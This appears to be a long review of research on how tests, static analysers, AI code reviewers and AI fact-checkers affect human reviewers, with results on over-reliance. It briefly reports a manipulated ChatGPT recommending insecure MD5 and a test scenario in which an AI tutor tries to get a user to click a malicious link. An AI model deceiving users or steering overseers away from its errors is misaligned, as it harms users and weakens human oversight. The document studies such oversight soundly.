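Tests are best at catching a wrong result when someone knows the right one. SWE-ABS's strengthened tests rejected 52 of Shen and colleagues' 55 wrong patches, while the best AI reviewer rejected 30. The comparison is unfair to the reviewer, because SWE-ABS had the official fix and the labels come largely from its tests.

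Analysers are best at finding known patterns in code that nobody has time to read. They can apply the same rule to every line of a project, while AI reviewers miss more bugs as a change gets larger.

AI reviewers can find faults that no rule or test covers. The wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study had all passed the benchmark's tests, but AI reviewers still rejected them in 205 reviews and identified the actual defect in 146 of those. A language model also found three WordPress vulnerabilities that Semgrep missed, though custom rules might have caught them.

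In CRBugBench's open-source tasks, the original human reviewers and Opus 5 together found 82.1% of the known bugs and missed the rest. Bugs that depend on unwritten knowledge of a project are especially hard to catch. A rule or test can catch them only if somebody writes that knowledge down, and an AI reviewer is unlikely to guess it.

AI reviewers are improving fast. The rise from 47.7% to 71.9% took five months, even if part of it came from longer lists of comments. Fixed rules can also improve, but only when someone changes them. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to CodeQL's Java rules that removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept seven of eight correct warnings. These changes make the warnings more worth reading but don't find any new bugs.

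Static analysers need new rules to find more bugs, and there seems to be plenty of room for them. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study by Mehrpour and LaToza, who turned problems that people had found in code reviews into rules. They estimate that analysers could catch up to three-quarters of bugs if somebody wrote all the rules, but real tools are far from that.

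Language models can now do much of that writing, so progress in AI also improves the fixed checks. A 2025 attempt to strengthen SWE-bench Verified's tests with a language model exposed wrong patches in only 10 of the 500 tasks. SWE-ABS later did so in 251 tasks, for about $5 per improved task. But people still had to inspect all 500 tasks to find the 53 with over-strict tests.

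## What tests and AI reviews do to human code reviewers

An aid that finds bugs is useful only if the reviewer then makes better decisions. People working with CriticGPT, for example, removed some of its false bug reports but did not help it catch more real bugs. Researchers measure such effects by giving people similar code with and without an aid and comparing what they catch. The experiments tend to be small, partly because professional programmers are hard to recruit.

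### Starting from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, to review short Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

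- with no AI help,
- starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or extend, or
- starting from a perfect review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this one themselves, had ChatGPT reword it and told participants that it was automatic.

| Result (24 reviews per condition) | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
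| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewer's confidence, average out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence are not statistically significant.

Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers added few of the rest. ChatGPT missed that one program's hexadecimal conversion used base 8 instead of base 16. A unit test could easily have caught this bug, since the program would convert 255 to 377 instead of FF.

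Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra problems averaged 1.6. In one low-rated comment, ChatGPT suggested adding explanations to a method that was already fairly clear.

The AI review also influenced where people looked. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The order of files can also shift attention. Tufano and colleagues mention an experiment with 106 people who were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

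This narrowing is harmful if people and the AI would otherwise catch different problems. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the planted problems alone and then adds any others among the 42% that ChatGPT found. If the two miss problems independently, together they miss 0.50 × 0.58, or 29%, and find 71%. The real share found would probably be lower, since both are likely to find the easy problems. But their comments can differ a lot. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested, and about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful.

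Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers finish their own review before reading the AI's. They expect this order to improve the review but not to save time, though they did not test it.

The experiment included so few reviews that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Its published estimates are consistent with ChatGPT's review having halved the odds of finding a planted problem or doubled them. Tufano and colleagues say that the study may be too small and that others should repeat it.

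The perfect review suggests what a much better critic could do. Reviewers kept nearly all its comments and so usually reported every planted problem. They saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The perfect review contained no false complaints, so someone who accepted every comment without checking would have done just as well, and the result doesn't show that people can tell good comments from bad ones.

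### AI reviewers in companies

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied three software projects at Beko, a home appliance company, before and after each adopted an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The study covered 4,335 pull requests, 1,568 of them from after the change. The AI reviewer left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while human reviewers left about 0.3 both before and after.

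Developers labelled 73.8% of the AI's comments "resolved", which was supposed to mean that they had made the suggested change. This figure may overstate how useful the comments were, because developers had to label every comment before they could complete a pull request, and some may have picked "resolved" just to finish. The figure also doesn't account for bugs that the AI reviewer missed.

The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but the projects differed:

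| Project | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments per pull request before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

On the management platform, changes went through twice as fast and people wrote far fewer comments. The AI reviewer may have caught the problems that people used to raise, or people may have stopped looking. One developer at the company worried that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". To find out which happened, someone would have to count the bugs that turned up later. The study also had no comparison group, so summer holidays or other changes may explain some of the differences.

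Several later trials asked developers for their opinions. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine expert developers used an AI reviewer for fifteen days, and four said it saved them time. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried an AI review shown at the start and an assistant they could question when they wanted. They generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. So developers seem to like seeing the AI review first, which Tufano and colleagues advise against.

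Stronger models would change the human reviewer's task. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tests more recent models on benchmark programs, without human reviewers. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs, but when they had to explain their verdicts, they rejected 14–16% of the correct ones in an audited set. If 10 programs in 100 were faulty, such a model would correctly reject about 10 and wrongly reject 13 or 14. The person using it would rarely need to search for missed bugs but would have to recognise many false alarms. The perfect review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment contained no false alarms.

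These faults were planted, and AI reviewers miss far more of the faults in real patches. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the 29-developer experiment and the Beko study when they warned against trusting AI reviews too much.

### Answering questions about tests

TiCoder, a research tool, asks the person small questions about what a program should do instead of presenting a review. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

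1. The person describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
3. The machine runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
4. The tool chooses the test that best separates the programs and asks the person whether it should pass.
5. The person answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined", which means that the function has no correct result for that input.
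6. The tool discards the programs that contradict the answer. It can then ask another question.
7. At the end, the person receives the remaining programs and the approved tests.

To choose a question, the tool divides the remaining programs into those that pass a test and those that fail it, leaving out any that crash. The test's score is

score = number of programs in the smaller group / number in the larger group

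An even split scores 1 and is the most useful, because either answer removes half of the programs. If all the programs pass, the question doesn't separate them and scores 0.

Suppose someone wants a function that accepts a text only if it consists of two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. In this version of the paper's example, the model writes three programs. Program A wrongly allows capital letters and extra underscores, program B wrongly allows extra underscores, and program C is correct. The model also writes three tests, each of which passes if the function accepts a certain text.

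| The test expects the function to accept | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Hello_world` | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0/3 = 0 |

The first two tests have the same score, so the tool could ask about either. If it asks about `aa_bb_cc`, the person answers that the test should fail, and the tool discards A and B. If it starts with `Hello_world`, the same answer removes only A. The `aa_bb_cc` test then splits B and C evenly and scores 1, and a second question leaves only C.

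Without the person's answers, the tool would rank program A highest because A passes all three tests, two of which are wrong. If the person approved one of the wrong tests, the tool would discard C, the only correct program.

A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. In one case, 8 programs passed a test that used an empty list, 11 failed it, and another 61 crashed. The test's score of 8/11, or 0.73, was the highest of any test. But the task didn't define a result for an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which removed no programs.

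Fakhoury and colleagues tried TiCoder with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. For each of three tasks, there were four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct program. The participants had to pick the correct one or say that there was none, and they could run the code. Each participant tried three versions of the assistant:

| What the person did first | Average correctness (0 to 1) | Mental workload (0 to 100) | Average time |
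|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all five programs appeared | 0.40 | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Said whether two tests should pass | 0.84 | 28 | 284 seconds |
| Stated the correct output for two inputs | 0.64 | 30 | 254 seconds |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 0.64 is not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced workload, but the differences in time were not significant. The published averages are consistent with 6 correct choices out of 15, 11 out of 13 and 11 out of 17, so two or three different answers would have changed them noticeably.

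The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of thinking about tests from the effect of having fewer programs to judge. People who answered the test questions correctly saw only three or four programs. Someone choosing at random would be right 25–33% of the time, compared with 20% for five programs. That difference is much too small to explain the whole improvement, but having less to read would also help people who weren't guessing.

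Another complication is that the model wrote the tests, including the expected results. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected result approved it, but half of the people who had to give the answer themselves said 3. Seeing the correct answer probably helped. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the mistake if the expected result had been 3.

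Participants did reject some wrong tests. In the underscore task, both tests expected the wrong result, and every participant who judged them said they should fail. Fakhoury and colleagues still regard mistaken answers as a critical risk and think people need an option to skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on two benchmarks with a simulated user who always knew the right result. On one, a single pass-or-fail question raised the share of correct GPT-4 programs from 67% to 82%. Real users would probably gain less. TiCoder might also work less well on large programs, where a test may need a complicated set-up that is hard for a person to judge.

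### Seeing what the code does

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, studied a display that shows the values of variables beside each line of code and updates them whenever the person edits the code. It does not indicate whether the code is correct. Of the 17 participants, mostly students, eight had this display, and the other nine could run the code and print values themselves. Everyone worked on two tasks, each with five AI-written programs to choose from.

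In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and break ties by choosing the pair that comes first in the alphabet. All five AI-written programs were wrong. In the text `gtgtagag`, for example, `gt` and `ag` both occur twice, so the answer is `ag`. A program that keeps the first pair to reach the highest count returns `gt`. That answer looks plausible on its own, but anyone who sees the two equal counts may notice the tie.

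Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at such intermediate values, while only one of the others did. Three people without the display accepted a wrong program. One of them relied on a code comment that incorrectly said the program handled ties alphabetically. AI reviewers made a similar mistake when they believed the explanation in the Selenium change.

In the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, three people without the display ran out of time before they could judge the programs. So all six failures in the experiment came from the group without live programming, and five people accounted for them.

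The difference is not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.206 for each). If the display had no effect, three failures among these 17 people would all fall in the same group about 21% of the time. The contrast is stronger when both tasks are counted together: five of the nine people in one group failed at least once, and none of the eight in the other did. A split this extreme would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but Ferdowsi and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and it mixes people who accepted wrong code with people who were too slow.

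The display reduced most kinds of mental workload in the data task but not in the letter-pair task. Ferdowsi and colleagues suspect that participants found the letter-pair task tiring because they had to fix the program after finding the fault. Live programming suits small, self-contained programs with short inputs, because on larger ones the list of values could become too long to read.

Another small experiment, which Tufano and colleagues summarise, tested SemCIA, a tool that identifies which other parts of a program a change affects. Eleven practitioners and students each reviewed one change with the tool and one without it. With the tool, they found more bugs and worked faster. These results are encouraging for tools that show people facts about the code, but no experiment here compared such a tool directly with an AI review.

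### Why developers ignore warnings

A fixed tool can't help someone who has stopped reading its warnings. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on static analysers that look for security flaws. More than two-thirds mentioned false alarms as a problem for developers, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common complaint, poorly presented output. These figures measure how often researchers discuss a problem, not necessarily how much it bothers developers.

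Ignoring warnings can be reasonable. In the Tencent sample, about one warning in four was real and each took 10 to 20 minutes to check, so developers spent roughly an hour to find each real bug. That may be worthwhile for a security flaw in a payment system, but not for an untidy variable name. If only one warning in twenty were real in another project, each real bug would take about five hours to find.

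Wadhams and colleagues also found complaints about tools that take hours to set up, interrupt people's work or report a problem without suggesting a fix. Many tools produce files meant for other programs, whose thousands of lines are hard for people to read. In several of the papers, developers gradually used a tool less until it no longer served its purpose. The review recommends fast tools with readable reports and automatic fixes. It also cites a 2010 paper on a Google campaign in which developers fixed many overlooked problems after warnings drew their attention to them.

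Developers can put a false alarm on an ignore list so that the analyser won't raise it again. This works well with a fixed rule, although someone should recheck the warning if the code around it changes. An AI reviewer, however, may produce new comments on the same code. At Beko, one developer complained that each fix triggered another review, whose comments were often redundant.

AI tools can cause warning fatigue too. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises a study by Steenhoek and colleagues, in which 17 professional developers used an AI security plug-in on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 11% of the developers surveyed had sometimes scaled back AI reviews, and one recalled colleagues calling a tool "way too verbose". In the same survey, 45% frequently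 saw AI comments that the code's author had not answered.

### How people check AI-written code

In the same survey, 46% of respondents often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for signs of this in open-source projects for AI research and development. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line, though better code would also need fewer comments.

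Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code may account for much of the gap.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people read code differently if they think an AI wrote it. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. They labelled certain passages as written by an AI model, although people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could isolate the label's effect.

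Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The largest difference was for a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they didn't read it in finer detail. Several participants nevertheless said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly.

Some participants' prior trust in AI also influenced what they looked for. Those who trusted it more tended to expect correct logic and looked for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Misplaced trust could therefore let a logical error through. The label also showed the request that had supposedly produced the code, and seven of the 32 participants checked the code against it.

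Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more faults in labelled code, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Helpful or Harmful?* also describes an experiment with 76 people in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure method of protecting data. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame participants' over-reliance.

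Outside laboratories, many people use simpler checks. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task for which they had used AI and how they had judged the result. They collected the answers in July and August 2025, mostly from US universities. In 506 usable accounts, the scientists mentioned these checks, among others:

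| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Asked another AI model | 0.4% |

Some people will have used checks they didn't mention. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of tests. Even so, few scientists appear to have used the fixed checks that professional programmers rely on. Scientific code can be hard to test, because a researcher exploring new data may not know what the right result looks like.

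Scientists' confidence in their ability to judge the AI's output was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task than to the checks they used. It was not reliably related to which of the common checks they reported. Less experienced programmers also tended to trust the tool more than themselves. Too few people had used test suites for O'Brien and colleagues to tell whether the suites increased confidence.

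## What evidence and AI verdicts do to human fact-checkers

A programmer can check a doubtful function by running it, but someone who doubts the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" has to find sources, judge whether they are reliable and decide whether they support every part of the sentence. An AI model can help by finding sources, picking out passages, explaining what they imply or giving a verdict. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which of these kinds of help improve people's judgement and which mislead them.

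### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with special training in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct one.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training for this task. It works in five steps:

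1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations, with links.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if all its claims do.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence. A simple program threw out runs with formal faults, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict among the remaining runs became the checker's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

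The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers without special training, who could search the web but had no AI help, averaged 75.1%. A majority vote of several workers was right on 80.6%.

However, the checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority votes were right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide these 280 sentences and the checker decide the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they report results on, so it may work less well on new ones.

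### Ten groups, one AI checker

People were better than the checker on these 280 sentences, but they still made many mistakes. The next experiment tested whether the checker's work could still help them. Ten groups, averaging about 72 workers each, rated sentences on which the checker was unsure. Nobody belonged to two groups, so experience with one kind of help could not affect how people used another.

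One group had no AI help. Eight groups saw different selections from the checker's output:

- the search results, with links and short extracts,
- the quotations that the checker had chosen, always together with the search results,
- its reasoning about each claim,
- its verdicts, and
- its confidence.

The last group saw a "debate" between two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The debate did not include confidence scores. All the groups that received help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

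Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares them with no help and with a fuller version.

| What workers saw | Overall accuracy | When the checker's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
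| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the split results.

Quotations helped people when the AI checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than they would have done alone, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. With a bare verdict, or with reasoning but no verdict, people also did worse when the checker was wrong, but not significantly.

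Search results alone did not significantly change accuracy (68.7%), although workers spent the longest on them. The debate group had the lowest accuracy (64.9%), but it was not significantly different from that of workers with no help. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest version, and the researchers suspect that many workers ignored it.

The overall benefit of the quotations is less certain than the table suggests. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. Even if none of them had an effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good. The harm from reasoning with verdicts is more certain, with a p-value below 0.001.

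### Which part was an instrument?

Evidence-only assistance in this experiment gave people facts and left the decision to them, but a language model wrote the search queries and picked the quotations. That makes it less like a fixed tool than it may seem. The quotations also came from a run that had reached the checker's majority verdict, so they could easily have leaned towards that verdict.

The only instrument was the program that threw out faulty runs. It checked that each quotation matched the text in the search results word for word, as a citation verifier also does. It also required the model to cite at least one source for each claim and to use every source it listed. It could not determine whether a source was trustworthy or whether a quotation left out an important condition.

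Because of the word-for-word check, workers didn't have to wonder whether the model had invented a quotation. It is unclear how much this helped, since no group saw unchecked quotations. The model's choice of quotations probably mattered too, because the search results alone had so little effect. The experiment therefore supports AI that produces checkable evidence more than it supports fixed tools on their own.

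A model can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, for example by finding the right page and misreading it. Someone who sees only the quotation can still reach the right answer, but someone who also sees the model's explanation may repeat its mistake. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be why quotations did no harm when the verdict was wrong.

### When the workers had practised

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, so they could take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. With the checker's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%.

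| Who decided | Accuracy | Correct sentences out of 1,918 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI checker alone | 87.7% | 1,682 |
| The checker, with unaided people on the 280 | 89.3% | 1,713 |
| The checker, with evidence-assisted people on the 280 | 91.3% | 1,751 |

The last two rows aren't a fair comparison, because the evidence-assisted ratings came later, when many workers had already practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the high score.

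The final wave of experiments suggests that practice contributed a lot to accuracy. By then, unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Combining their majority votes with the checker raised accuracy to 90.3%. When workers also had quotations, the combined accuracy was 90.5%, so the evidence added almost nothing.

The checker's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, could still mislead practised workers. Their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw it. Quotations may mainly help beginners, because they reduce the need for searching, which experienced fact-checkers already do well. An organisation with a stable team of reviewers should therefore test an aid again after a few months, since the reviewers may no longer benefit from it.

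### Passages or explanations?

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, with the aim of fooling readers. The workers formed five groups of 16:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
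|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half with the passages. These averages hide the cases where ChatGPT was wrong, in which workers who read its explanation did worse than those who had no help. Showing the passages as well did not significantly reduce this harm. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so workers who read its explanations would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

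The passages had more effect here than the search results did in the DeepMind experiment, perhaps because the unaided workers here saw only the claim, while the DeepMind workers could search the web in every group. A neural network had ranked the passages, so they were not the output of an inspectable rule either. For 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked at least one sentence needed to judge the claim, and people did worse on those claims.

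Arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but also made people less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Readers could catch some of the bad arguments just by reading carefully. For example, when told to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted it. Other mistakes could only be caught by checking a source. ChatGPT supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins by repeating the ranking and attributing it to Wikipedia.

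In the group that saw a single explanation, self-contradictions like the one about Neptune accounted for 41% of the cases in which people rejected a wrong explanation. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining errors harder to notice.

### How accurate does the AI have to be?

An explanation can still produce better average results than passages if the AI is right often enough. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, replacing passages with an explanation gained 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lost 19 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gains and losses cancel out when

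8p = 19(1 − p)

This gives p = 19/27, or about 70%. The same calculation for the DeepMind experiment, comparing quotations with and without the reasoning and verdicts, gives about 74%. Above this level, people would do better on average with the verdicts.

But when the AI is that accurate, accepting all its answers works even better. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time and people had responded to its explanations in the same way, they would have been right on 87% of the claims it got right and 35% of those it got wrong, or about 82% overall. Accepting every verdict would have given 90%. An overseer helps only by catching the AI's errors, and in both experiments people were better at catching them without its explanation.

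People don't always follow bad advice, though. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines an AI assistant that helps people review the judgments courts give when one side fails to respond. The assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used it followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

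Another option is to let people open the evidence when they want it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts saw an AI system's verdict on a claim and its level of certainty, and could click to read the sources it used. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reprints the study, reports that people relied on the evidence in every version of the experiment. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Checking the evidence only in those cases is a sensible way to save time, but it gives little protection against a wrong explanation that sounds convincing.

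The participants also tried to judge how reliable the sources were, even though the researchers had hidden the sources' names. An aid for real fact-checkers should show those names.

### The cost of checking

One common explanation of over-reliance is that people are naturally biased towards trusting machines. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people instead weigh up, perhaps without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. In a simplified version of this account, a check is worthwhile if

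chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in ten and a missed error wastes an hour. A check that always reveals the error saves six minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. If the check reveals only half of the errors, it is worth doing only if it takes less than three minutes.

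On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage, so people may read neither and accept the verdict.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits to take and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Highlighting the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, because following a line is much easier than searching for a path. It did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, which people could solve themselves with less effort.

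A written version of the same route ("left, up, right") worked no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because it took so much effort to follow. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed the AI when it was wrong.

These explanations always revealed the AI's mistake, whereas a language model's explanation may hide it. The blue line showed exactly where the route broke a rule, much as an instrument's warning would, but few factual claims can be tested so simply.

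The account fits some of the fact-checking results. A short quotation is easier to check against a claim than a page of search results, and only the quotations helped. However, workers who saw quotations spent more time on each sentence than those without help. The quotations may have made checking seem more worthwhile, for example by giving people a promising page to open.

The effect of money is harder to reconcile with the account. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but the bonus did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts. Perhaps extra effort helps more reliably in a maze than in fact-checking. Anyone who follows the line carefully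 will find the wall, but a fact-checker can read for another ten minutes and still find nothing that contradicts a false claim.

### Two likely answers

Showing people two possible answers might encourage them to compare the two instead of accepting one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. They used 122 questions on which the model was unsure, with tasks including science, reading comprehension, finding facts and detecting deceptive AI behaviour.

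People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people improved from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other questions, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which is not a significant change. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

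Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but on average people did no worse with the suggestions than without them, even when the model was wrong. Individual questions show some signs of harm. On 15 of the 191 questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people gave a wrong answer with them, although most had been right without help. Eight of the 15 were among the 30 fact-finding questions. Each majority came from only a few people, so chance could explain some of these reversals.

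The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Both findings fit the view that people's reliance on AI suggestions depends on how much effort checking takes.

The researchers also had the model divide each question into smaller ones and give people only those on which it had low confidence. This seemed to help with fact-finding, but it failed on every question about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When a model chooses what people examine, it can cause them to miss an error even if it gives no verdict.

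Choosing which cases to send to people was difficult too. The DeepMind approach works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Combining the model with unaided people raised accuracy on the full test set of 952 questions only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to measure reliably.

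### Deferring when unsure

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never catches an AI error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions after talking to a language model. On the general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages at all.

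The researchers suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for an expected score of 55. A model is right on 70% of all the questions. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the pair scores 82. That is higher than either would score alone, but the person catches none of the model's 18 errors on those 60 questions.

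This strategy becomes less useful as models improve and the person knows better than the model on fewer questions. The evidence for it is indirect, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

Recchia and colleagues also tested people who had time to check. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

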